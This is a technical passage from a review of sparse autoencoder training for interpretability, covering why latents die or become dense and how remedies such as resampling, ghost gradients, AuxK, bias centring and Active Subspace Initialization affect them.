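Making the dictionary sixteen times wider, with the same $k$, only doubles the number of latents that can fire at the start. With 131,072 latents, $t_k$ rises to about 3.30, and about 950 latents can fire at $\gamma = 5$.

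The number of tokens counted matters less here than for latents that fire rarely. At $\gamma = 5$, 22.8% of latents are dead by ReLU over 10,000 tokens and 17.1% over a million.

A large mean also produces dense latents. The distribution of shifts is symmetric, so as many latents start out above zero on every token as below it. At $\gamma = 20$, about 42% of the latents in a ReLU dictionary would fire on every token at the start of training.

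### Testing the formulas

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations. In their standard setup, each sample combined five of 100 random feature directions in a 50-dimensional space, and they varied $\gamma$ from about 1 to 50 by adding a constant to one dimension. Their default dictionary had 100 latents and a $k$ of 5, so its width matched the total number of features and its L0 matched the number active in each sample. Neither surplus width nor low L0 could therefore explain any dead latents.

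The share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$. The share dead by ReLU closely followed the formula and levelled off near 50%, while the TopK formula became accurate above a $\gamma$ of about 3. The relationship held when Simon and colleagues varied the width and $k$. It also held when they kept the mean fixed and changed the spread, which confirms that the ratio matters, not just the size of the mean.

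They then measured $\gamma$ and the share of latents that were dead at the start of training for 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 for latents dead by TopK and 0.82 for latents dead by ReLU. The formulas contain no fitted constants, so this is a fairly demanding test. However, only 87 of the 454 combinations come from language models, and layers of the same model are not independent.

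The measured value of $\gamma$ also depends on whether activations are normalised. Simon and colleagues normalise each token's activation before computing the mean and spread, because differences in overall size between tokens inflate the spread $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look too small. These differences don't affect which latents reach the top $k$, since doubling all the numbers in an activation doubles every pre-activation and leaves the ranking unchanged. In DINOv3-7B, a large image model, layers with a higher unnormalised $\gamma$ tended to have fewer dead latents (a correlation of −0.61), because the layers with the worst offsets also had the most uneven token sizes.

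The most direct evidence that the mean causes dead latents is that subtracting it cut their share at the start of training from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero for ESM3, a protein language model.

### Recovery during training

Many latents that start dead can revive. A dead latent's encoder weights receive no gradient from the main loss, so it can start to fire only if something else changes. Simon and colleagues studied this with synthetic activations in runs of up to 2 million steps, or about 8 billion samples at 4,096 per step.

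Latents that are above zero on some inputs but never among the $k$ largest recover fairly quickly. The latents that point towards the mean fire on every sample at first and soon learn to reproduce the mean. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the activation needed to be in the top $k$, and other latents begin to reach it. At $\gamma = 20$ this takes about 200,000 steps. Recovery takes about as long when the bias is frozen at its starting value, so it does not depend on learning the bias.

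Latents that are always below zero depend entirely on the bias to revive. The encoder subtracts the bias from every activation, so the shift disappears as the bias approaches the mean. These latents stayed dead for the whole run when the bias was frozen. When the bias was trained normally at $\gamma = 20$, their number fell slowly and had not reached zero after 2 million steps.

The bias takes longer to reach a larger mean. When $\gamma$ was 5 or less, it reached about 99% of the mean within roughly 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had reached about 90% when $\gamma$ was 20, but only 50 to 70% when $\gamma$ was 30 or more. In the runs with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of all latents were still dead at the end.

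Simon and colleagues give two reasons for the slow progress. First, the gradient on an encoder weight grows with its input, while the gradient on the bias does not. When the mean is large, small changes to the weights are enough for the live latents to reproduce it, but the bias must change a lot. Second, once the live latents reproduce the mean, little error is left to move the bias. Simon and colleagues checked the second reason by freezing all the weights at $\gamma = 20$. The bias alone reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

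The falling bar also kills some latents. As live latents reduce their activations, some drop below zero on every input and become dead by ReLU. While the bar falls fastest, these new deaths offset about 29% of the revivals at $\gamma = 14$, 50% at $\gamma = 20$, and about 100% at $\gamma = 30$ or more. In that last range, the total number of dead latents hardly changes even though many latents are dying and reviving. The AuxK loss prevents most of these new deaths up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, but it does not speed up the bias.

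Real activations showed the same pattern. In one layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, the share of latents dead by TopK alone fell by 79 percentage points, while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. After 100,000 steps, the learned bias accounted for less than 0.3% of the mean.

Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the mean, which $\gamma$ does not capture. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead. The mean activation has a length of about 80,000 for AlphaFold3 and about 500 for the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer.

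### Where the formulas fail

The formula for latents dead by ReLU predicts too many deaths when signals have heavy tails (more frequent extreme values than in a normal distribution). In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 samples was typically about eight standard deviations above average, but the formula assumes 4.26. Latents with a shift of −6 standard deviations can therefore fire, though the formula counts them as dead. In the protein models where this was most visible, layers with a $\gamma$ between about 5 and 15 had 5 to 15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than predicted.

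The formulas predict too few deaths when the activations vary in only a few directions. The clearest case is the genomic model Evo1, where four of 4,096 principal components (independent directions of variation) account for 99% of the variance. Latents that happen to align with those four have much larger signals than the rest and take nearly all the places in the top $k$. Even with the mean removed, 73% of latents were dead at the start of training, and about 58% were still dead at the end. Simon and colleagues found milder forms of the same problem in the early layers of several protein and image models.

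Training can also kill latents that are alive at the start. In one experiment, a strong enough L1 penalty killed about 80% of latents even though the mean had been removed and none were dead initially. The dead latents in SynthSAEBench probably also died during training, because the constant offset in its data has length 0.5, compared with a typical activation length of 28, and even the most common feature adds only about 2 to the mean.

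### What to expect in a language-model dictionary

Surplus width is unlikely to explain many dead latents in the public dictionaries. Dorrell examined the layer 8 dictionary from Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 suite and estimated its $\lambda$ at about 2.3. The remaining error has a standard deviation of about 3 along its largest directions, so on some tokens the error must be longer than $\lambda$. By Dorrell's condition, more latents could still lower the loss. The comparison is rough because $\lambda$ varies between tokens and a real encoder may not be able to pick out exactly the tokens where a new latent would help. It fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reconstruction was worse in runs where many latents died.

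If SynthSAEBench's results carry over to language models, dictionaries trained with TopK or BatchTopK should have more dead latents at a low L0 than at a high one, given the same layer and width. Checking this requires counting activations over many tokens, because latents fire less often at a low L0 and a small sample would miss more of the live ones. One would also have to read the passages on which a latent fires, and see whether they have anything in common, to tell a stuck latent from one that tracks a very rare feature.

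If a large mean causes dead latents, dictionaries trained with the same settings on different layers of a model should have a larger share of dead latents where $\gamma$ is higher. Researchers can compute $\gamma$ from a batch of activations before training a dictionary. After training, they can check the pre-activations of the dead latents. A latent whose average pre-activation is more than about five standard deviations below zero is probably dead because of its shift. If the pre-activation is often positive but never among the $k$ largest, the latent is dead because others have larger pre-activations, and moving the bias may not help.

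Training length should also matter. The 200,000 steps the bias needed at a $\gamma$ of 5 or less come to about 820 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries were trained on 300 million tokens and those in Gemma Scope on between 4 and 16 billion. If the bias is learned at a similar speed in language models, even a moderate mean could have left dead latents in a dictionary trained as briefly as Bloom's, unless its bias started close to the mean. Training as long as Gemma Scope's should have revived them. At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 8 billion samples were not enough even in the toy experiments.

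## Resampling, auxiliary losses and initialisation

Some methods revive dead latents during training, while others set the starting weights or the training schedule so that few latents die. Either approach can bring the share of dead latents in a language-model dictionary below 1%, but the extra live latents do not always make the dictionary much better.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training moves each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error on one token, $w_i$ the encoder direction of latent $i$, and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The gradients of the squared error are

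$$\frac{\partial \lVert e \rVert^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot e)\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert e \rVert^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, e$$

With ReLU or TopK, the slope $\sigma'(z_i)$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it does not. Both gradients are therefore zero on any token where the latent does not fire, which for a dead latent is every token.

An inactive latent gets no gradient even if it would be very useful. Suppose $d_i$ has length 1, $d_i \cdot e$ is 5 and the pre-activation is −0.3. If the latent fired with a value of 5, it would cut the squared error by 25. But a slight change to $w_i$ leaves the pre-activation below zero, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero. An L1 penalty cannot help, because its gradient also contains the factor $\sigma'(z_i)$, which is zero here.

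### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues replaced the weights of dead latents outright:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, list the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Run the autoencoder on 819,200 random activations, and give each activation a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
3. For each dead latent, draw one activation with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new decoder direction.
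4. Use the same activation as the new encoder direction, but scale it to a fifth of the average encoder length among live latents. Set the encoder bias to zero.
5. Clear the optimiser's running averages for all the weights that have changed.

Squaring the loss favours badly reconstructed activations. An activation with a loss of 3 is nine times as likely to supply a new direction as one with a loss of 1. The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the rest of the dictionary less.

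Resampling takes little compute and can work well. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in each of their ReLU runs on GPT-2 small, and these dictionaries ended with about as few dead latents as their TopK ones, or fewer. The main weakness is the long wait between resets. Gao and colleagues tried intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 steps, or 1.6 and 3.3 billion tokens at their batch size. A latent that dies just after a reset stays dead until the next one, and a latent that dies after the last reset will probably stay dead.

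Resampling could also produce latents that fire on almost every token if the activations have a large constant mean that the decoder bias has not yet learned. When the mean is five times as large as the spread ($\gamma = 5$), a typical activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the mean, so the new latents would start out nearly parallel. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by initialising the decoder bias near the centre of the data.

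### Ghost gradients

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed an alternative in January 2024, in a research update called *Ghost Grads*. Their method gives dead latents a gradient at every step, with no need to wait for a reset. It builds a second reconstruction from the dead latents alone, with an exponential in place of ReLU:

$$g = \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} \exp(z_i)\, d_i$$

The method scales $g$ to half the length of the error $e$ and uses the squared distance between the scaled $g$ and $e$ as an extra loss. It then scales this loss to match the size of the main loss. The gradient calculation treats both scaling factors as constants.

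The exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent far below zero receives some gradient. The gradient shrinks quickly as the pre-activation falls, however, and a latent at −1 has about 8,100 times the weight of one at −10. The amount of computation also rises with the number of dead latents, because all of them take part in the second reconstruction on every token.

Anthropic soon dropped ghost gradients. Its April 2024 recipe, by Conerly, Templeton and colleagues, started the encoder parallel to the decoder and raised the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5% of training. These changes apparently kept enough latents alive to make resampling and ghost gradients unnecessary at the widths Anthropic then used. They were not enough at every width. Gao and colleagues cite a later Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Some researchers kept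 using ghost gradients. For example, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used them to train dictionaries on GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*.

### The AuxK loss

Gao and colleagues also trained dead latents to reconstruct the error, but they used only a limited number on each token. Their method takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations, a set $A$, and adds a second term to the loss:

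$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i \in A} \max(0, z_i)\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert e \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, until it fires again. The usual weight $\alpha$ is 1/32. Gao and colleagues set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the number of dimensions, which gives 512 for GPT-2 small. They found that training was not very sensitive to either setting. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried values of $k_{\text{aux}}$ from 256 to 2,048 on Llama-3.1-8B and also chose 512.

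The AuxK loss adds only about 10% to training compute, because it reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already computed, and computing those takes the most compute. In very large runs, the loss was occasionally undefined, so Gao and colleagues set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, based on a test on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents and $k = 32$. The test compared runs with and without AuxK, and with and without initialising the encoder as the decoder's transpose. With either remedy, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first and then generally fell for the rest of training. Most of the overall reduction came from using the two together. In the paper's largest dictionary, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, 7% of latents (about 1.1 million) were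 still dead with both remedies.

The 90% figure may not apply to narrower dictionaries, such as the 32,768-latent ones OpenAI released. Wang and colleagues found that, without AuxK, the share of dead latents for one residual-stream layer of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 27% with 16,384 latents to 61% with 65,536, at an L0 of 32 in both cases.

AuxK also works on text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained TopK dictionaries with 9,216 latents on Gemini embeddings of medical texts. They counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of the training passages or queries. AuxK cut the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4% at $k = 64$, and from 14.1% to 2.0% at $k = 128$. These are averages over three runs, which varied a good deal. Since the training set has only about 245,000 passages, some of these latents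 may be rare rather than dead. Bouchacourt and Brison had already initialised the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other and the bias at the centre of the data, but these two precautions alone did not prevent dead latents.

### Why AuxK depends on the mean

AuxK gives a gradient only to dead latents whose pre-activations are sometimes above zero but never among the $k$ largest. It applies ReLU to the pre-activations, so a latent whose pre-activation is below zero on every token gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss either.

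Simon and colleagues use this to explain why the benefit of AuxK depends on $\gamma$. AuxK mainly keeps live latents from dying as their activations shrink. When $\gamma$ is between 10 and 20, many of the latents that stay dead died this way, so preventing these deaths can determine whether the dictionary recovers. When $\gamma$ is 30 or more, most of the latents stuck below zero have been there since the start, and AuxK cannot revive them.

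The results on real models broadly fit this account. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, with a $\gamma$ of about 8, AuxK cut the final share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%. In the worst-affected model that Simon and colleagues tested, more than 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK.

With enough training, AuxK may still revive most dead latents at a high $\gamma$. In one synthetic experiment at $\gamma = 40$, it took about 800,000 steps, or 3.3 billion samples, to bring the share of dead latents close to zero. The same dictionary without AuxK had not recovered after 2 million steps.

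### Starting weights and gradual sparsity

Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose makes each latent useful from the first step. If a latent fires with value $a$ and its decoder direction has length 1, the squared error changes by

$$a^2 - 2a\,(d_i \cdot e)$$

At the start of training, the error $e$ is roughly the activation $x$. If $w_i = c\,d_i$ with $c > 0$, the latent fires with value $a = c\,(d_i \cdot x)$, and the change becomes $(c^2 - 2c)(d_i \cdot x)^2$. This is negative for any $c$ below 2, so firing reduces the error. If $w_i$ and $d_i$ are unrelated random directions, $d_i \cdot x$ is negative about half the time when the latent fires. In those cases firing increases the error, and the gradient pushes the pre-activation down towards zero. This calculation treats one latent on its own. When many fire together, their contributions overlap and $c$ has to be smaller.

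Initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder adds no training compute, and the two sets of weights can diverge during training. Gao and colleagues found that it also substantially improved the final reconstruction in a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 latents. Llama Scope used it throughout except in the transcoders, whose inputs and outputs have different distributions, so a direction suited to reading an MLP's input may not be suited to writing its output.

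Llama Scope gradually lowers $k$ during training from 4,096, the number of dimensions, which also gives latents a better start. When He and colleagues kept $k$ at its final value throughout, some latents did not fire until halfway through the run. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the average latent fires on 0.15% of tokens when $k$ is 50 and on 12.5% when $k$ is 4,096, so starting at 4,096 gives it about 80 times as many chances to learn at first. Gradually raising an L1 penalty works in a similar way.

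Llama Scope reports using no auxiliary loss because dead latents were rarely a problem. That seems too favourable for its attention dictionaries, in which Wang and colleagues, including several of the Llama Scope researchers, later found many dead latents.

Another method sets each encoder bias so that every latent starts with the same firing frequency. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *Dictionary learning optimization techniques* (2025). For a target frequency $r$, one can run a sample of activations through the encoder, find the value that the latent's pre-activation exceeds on a share $r$ of tokens, and set the bias to minus that value:

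$$b_i = -Q_{1-r}(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $Q_{1-r}$ is the $(1-r)$ quantile over the sample. Suppose the target firing frequency is 1% and the pre-activations of one latent are normally distributed around −10 with a standard deviation of 1. They exceed −7.67 on 1% of tokens, so the bias is +7.67. A latent with the same standard deviation centred on +10 gets a bias of −12.33. Both then fire on 1% of tokens. Simon and colleagues point out that the method implicitly corrects for the mean of the activations. It needs only one pass over a sample, but it sets the firing frequencies only at the start of training, so latents can still die later.

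### Starting the bias at the mean

A more direct correction is to start the decoder bias at the mean activation, which removes the constant shift before training. Simon and colleagues usually use the geometric median instead, the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled activations. It works better than the mean on certain models. The only extra work is computing it once, before training.

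This initialisation kept the share of dead latents near zero throughout training in the ESM3 layer where AuxK left about 25% dead. It did the same in the synthetic experiment at $\gamma = 40$ and cut the reconstruction error there by a factor of ten. It also made the share of dead latents much less sensitive to the learning rate.

The benefit is likely to be smaller for language models. The language model families GPT-2 and Pythia have a low $\gamma$, and centring made little difference to them. Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried, but they used only one middle layer of each.

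Not all published dictionaries use this precaution. Bricken et al. and Gao et al. started the decoder bias at the geometric median. He et al. started it at zero and rescaled the activations, but multiplying every activation by the same number leaves $\gamma$ unchanged.

Centring cannot stop latents from dying for other reasons, such as a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty. If the activations vary in only a few directions, Simon and colleagues recommend whitening, which rescales them to vary equally in every direction. Whitening removed the dead latents that remained after centring in the genomic model Evo1.

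### Low-rank attention outputs

The outputs of attention layers also vary in fewer directions than they have dimensions, though much less severely than Evo1's activations. Wang and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. They subtracted the mean from a matrix of activations and computed its singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$, which measure how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

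$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l}$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is nine times the other, the effective rank is only 1.4.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the directions were enough to recover 99% of the language-model performance lost by removing the attention output, compared with 97% of the directions for the residual stream. Wang and colleagues trace much of the difference to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, because this matrix shrinks some directions.

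They then trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, without AuxK. The table gives the share of latents that did not fire in 10 million tokens.

| Activations | Effective rank, out of 4,096 | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
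| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Attention outputs have far more dead latents at every L0. The dead share also rises as L0 falls in the five rows where it is more than negligible at some L0, as SynthSAEBench predicts. But effective rank cannot be the only cause, because the three residual-stream layers have almost the same rank and their dead shares at an L0 of 32 range from 0.26% to 45.7%.

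Wang and colleagues responded with Active Subspace Initialization, which starts every latent in the directions where the activations vary most:

1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Find the directions of greatest variation and keep the top 768 of 4,096 as the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project each onto these 768 dimensions, replacing $d_i$ with $VV^\top d_i$.
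4. Copy the transpose of the decoder into the encoder.

On average, a random direction has about 43% of its length within a given set of 768 dimensions, and the projection raises this to 100%. Projecting onto 256 to 2,048 dimensions worked well, but choosing the dimensions at random made the results worse. The method requires one matrix decomposition before training and no extra computation afterwards.

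The next table compares it with AuxK on attention outputs, for dictionaries of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 50. The error is normalised, and lower is better. In the plain dictionaries, the encoder already starts as the decoder's transpose, yet about half or more of the latents were still dead.

| Model and layer | Dead, plain TopK | Dead, AuxK | Dead, Active Subspace | Error, plain TopK | Error, AuxK | Error, Active Subspace |
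|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 78.8% | 0.3% | 16.2% | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 47.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 58.1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 49.7% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

In very wide dictionaries, Active Subspace Initialization left more latents dead than AuxK did. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to Adam, the usual optimiser, which scales each step by running averages of past gradients. These averages become out of date while a latent is inactive. At the usual settings, the first step after a long inactive period is about three times the normal size, which can make the latent dead again. SparseAdam, a variant, updates the averages only when the latent has a gradient.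 Combining it with Active Subspace Initialization cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary with a million latents.

The method does not combine well with annealing $k$. While $k$ is high, the latents drift out of the chosen subspace, and most of the benefit is gone by the time $k$ reaches its target. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in JumpReLU dictionaries whose L0 started high. They suggest training on activations reduced to the chosen dimensions until L0 reaches its target, then continuing in the full space. The method made little difference in the residual stream, where the effective rank is already high.

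Why it works is less certain, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether low rank causes dead latents. Simon and colleagues found that centring alone left many latents dead only when the effective rank was below about 2% of the dimensions. This is much lower than the 60% for attention outputs, although the two groups may calculate effective rank differently. The mean could also play a part, because Wang and colleagues started both biases at zero and their projection removes any part of the mean outside the chosen subspace. Training with the bias at the mean but without the projection would help to separate the two explanations.

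### Useful or merely alive

A latent can count as alive and still contribute very little. AuxK stops training a latent as soon as it fires, so one that fires about once in 10 million tokens can stay near the threshold between dead and alive indefinitely. AuxK also trains up to 512 dead latents to reconstruct the error together, but in normal use only $k$ latents fire on each token, often 50 or fewer. A latent that helps reconstruct the error as one of 512 may therefore rarely be among the $k$ largest activations.

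Reconstruction error seems to depend on more than the number of live latents. On layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B at an L0 of 70, Wang and colleagues found about 8,850 dead latents in the plain dictionary. AuxK and Active Subspace Initialization each revived nearly all of them, but AuxK reduced the error by only 0.8%, compared with 2.5% for Active Subspace Initialization. On layer 7, Active Subspace Initialization left about 5,200 fewer latents alive than AuxK but still gave better reconstruction. The latents that AuxK revived there still helped, since AuxK lowered the error by 9%. Some of the advantage of Active Subspace Initialization may come from improving latents that would have been alive anyway.

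Wang and colleagues also checked whether the latents were interpretable. They scored 50 latents from a plain dictionary and 50 from one with Active Subspace Initialization, without knowing which dictionary each came from. In the first group, 30 latents had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 31 in the second. The additional live latents therefore do not seem much worse than the others, though a sample this small could miss a moderate difference.

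Reviving latents brought no measurable gain for the text embeddings. Bouchacourt and Brison used their dictionaries to search for relevant medical passages. Adding AuxK left the results about the same on the collection used for training. On five other collections, each tested at two values of $k$, it worsened the results in three of the ten comparisons and left them about the same in the other seven. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1 out of 100 on a standard score for the ten highest-ranked passages. These dictionaries also had an extra loss for matching queries to passages, so the result may not hold for ordinary sparse autoencoders.

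The strongest evidence that preventing dead latents improves a dictionary comes from Simon and colleagues. On synthetic data with known features, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without it. On ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent could identify well. A dictionary of 8,192 latents captured 73 without centring and 127 with it, while a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100. Normalising each activation separately instead reduced the dead share on ESM3 to about 20%, but the dictionary captured fewer concepts than with no treatment.

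## How TopK and JumpReLU change firing rates

Each activation function has its own way of keeping latents sparse, and both the function and the sparsity method affect how many latents die or become dense. In published comparisons, the number of dead latents depends mostly on the rest of the training recipe. However, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries tend to have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty.

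### How latents fall silent

In a ReLU autoencoder, the L1 penalty can turn weak latents off. Let $r$ be the amount of a latent's decoder direction that remains in the activation after the other latents have made their contributions. If the decoder direction has length 1, the part of the loss that depends on the latent's value $f$ is

$$(r - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The best value is $f = r - \lambda/2$, or zero if $r$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should have the value 1 gets only 0.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate shrinkage, the tendency of L1 to make activations too small. At the same $\lambda$, a latent that should have the value 0.4 gets zero. If $r$ doesn't exceed $\lambda/2$ on any token, training pushes the pre-activation to zero or below on every token,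 and the latent stops receiving gradients.

TopK has no sparsity penalty. A latent with positive pre-activations can still die if they are never among the $k$ largest, and it can revive if other latents' pre-activations fall. Gao and colleagues point out that TopK without an encoder bias is equivalent to JumpReLU with a threshold set for each token so that exactly $k$ latents fire.

An ordinary JumpReLU latent can fire however strong the others are, but it dies if its threshold ends up above its largest pre-activation.

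### How training sets the threshold

On a single token, the JumpReLU loss gives the threshold no useful gradient, because a slight change almost never affects which latents fire. The average loss over all tokens does change smoothly, because a few pre-activations always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Jumping Ahead*, derived its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot e \;\big|\; z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

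Here $e$ is the reconstruction error and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. Raising the threshold turns off some activations, which worsens the reconstruction but lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ for each one. In the simplest case, the pre-activation $z$ equals $r$, so firing reduces the squared error by $z^2$. The threshold then settles where $z^2 = \lambda$, which is 0.5 if $\lambda$ is 0.25.

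Training estimates this slope from the pre-activations in a batch that fall within a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold. Each of these contributes $(2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot e - \lambda)/\varepsilon$, and the rest contribute nothing. This is a straight-through estimator, which means the autoencoder uses the real jump to compute its output, but training replaces the jump's missing slope with an artificial one. The table shows which weights get a signal when the threshold is 1.0 and the window is 0.2 wide.

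| Pre-activation | Does the latent fire? | Signal to encoder and decoder | Signal to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.05 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.95 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.4 | No | No | No |

A latent that peaks at 0.95 can still recover, because its threshold falls if firing would reduce the error by enough. A latent that never rises above 0.9 gets no signal. A latent can also end up there because of its threshold. If firing reduces the error by less than $\lambda$ even where the latent is strongest, the threshold keeps rising until every pre-activation is below the window. The threshold then stops moving, and the latent can fire again only if something else changes, such as the decoder bias.

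JumpReLU thresholds can also fall too slowly during training. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU autoencoders trained with added noise and a target L0 of 256. At the two noisiest settings, L0 dropped to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

The starting values in *Jumping Ahead* help keep latents alive early in training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale the activations to a mean squared length of 1 and set both the initial threshold and the window width to 0.001. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the pre-activations of a random direction then have a standard deviation of about 0.016, assuming centred activations and no encoder bias. Each latent would initially fire on about 47% of tokens, and about 100 tokens in a batch of 4,096 would fall in its window. The penalty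 rises to full strength over the first 10,000 steps. Training therefore starts with almost every latent dense and gradually makes them sparser, much as Llama Scope does by lowering $k$.

Later recipes use wider windows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set both the initial threshold and the window width to 1.0 for SynthSAEBench. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues use a width of 2. Relative to the scale of the activations, both windows appear to be at least about thirty times as wide as the original. A wider window gives a signal to more latents but makes the estimated slope less accurate.

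The Anthropic recipe also lets the estimated gradient reach all the weights, and it adds a small loss for inactive latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives this loss, apart from its weight, as

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \sum_i \max(0,\ \theta_i - z_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The gradient of the pre-activation loss raises a latent's pre-activation by the same amount however far below the threshold it is. The loss can therefore act on a latent whose pre-activation is below zero on every token, which AuxK cannot. Conerly and colleagues found it extremely helpful for reducing dead latents. They give it a weight of only 0.000003, because most latents are inactive on most tokens and the gradients add up. JumpReLU nevertheless remained unpopular for some time. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post, explains that most practitioners preferred BatchTopK because it was much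 easier to train.

### What it costs to fire often

An L1 penalty grows in proportion to a latent's value, while a count-based penalty is the same for any value above the threshold. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 for both. A latent with the value 1 adds 0.2 to the loss under either penalty, but a latent with the value 6 adds 1.2 under L1 and only 0.2 under the count. If the second latent fires at that value on 300 of 1,000 tokens, it adds a total of 360 under L1 and 60 under the count. A count-based penalty therefore penalizes strong, frequent latents much less, relative to weak ones, than L1 does.

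The two penalties also act on different latents. L1 pushes down every latent on every token where it fires. The count-based penalty in *Jumping Ahead* acts only through the threshold, and only when a pre-activation is in the window. If a latent's values range from 5 to 7 and its threshold is 0.5, this penalty never affects it, even if it fires on every token. Under L1, the loss would fall if the decoder bias took over part of the constant 5, since the latent's values would then be smaller. The count-based penalty would not fall until some of the values dropped below the threshold.

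Anthropic's 2025 recipe uses a compromise penalty, $\tanh(4 f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2)$. With a decoder direction of length 1, the penalty is 0.38 at an activation of 0.1 and 0.999 at an activation of 1, and it hardly increases after that. It therefore probably allows dense latents too, and an earlier Anthropic experiment with a tanh penalty produced very frequent latents.

With TopK, a latent that fires takes one of the $k$ places on that token, whatever its value. A dense latent is useful if it reduces the error more than the latent it displaces would. As $k$ grows, the displaced latents become weaker, so dense latents are more likely to be useful. When $k$ is close to the number of dimensions, an autoencoder can reach a low error by learning the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and using them on almost every token. Gao and colleagues looked for such solutions in GPT-2 small,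 which has 768 dimensions. Many dense latents began to appear at around $k = 256$ and especially at $k = 512$, where the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret.

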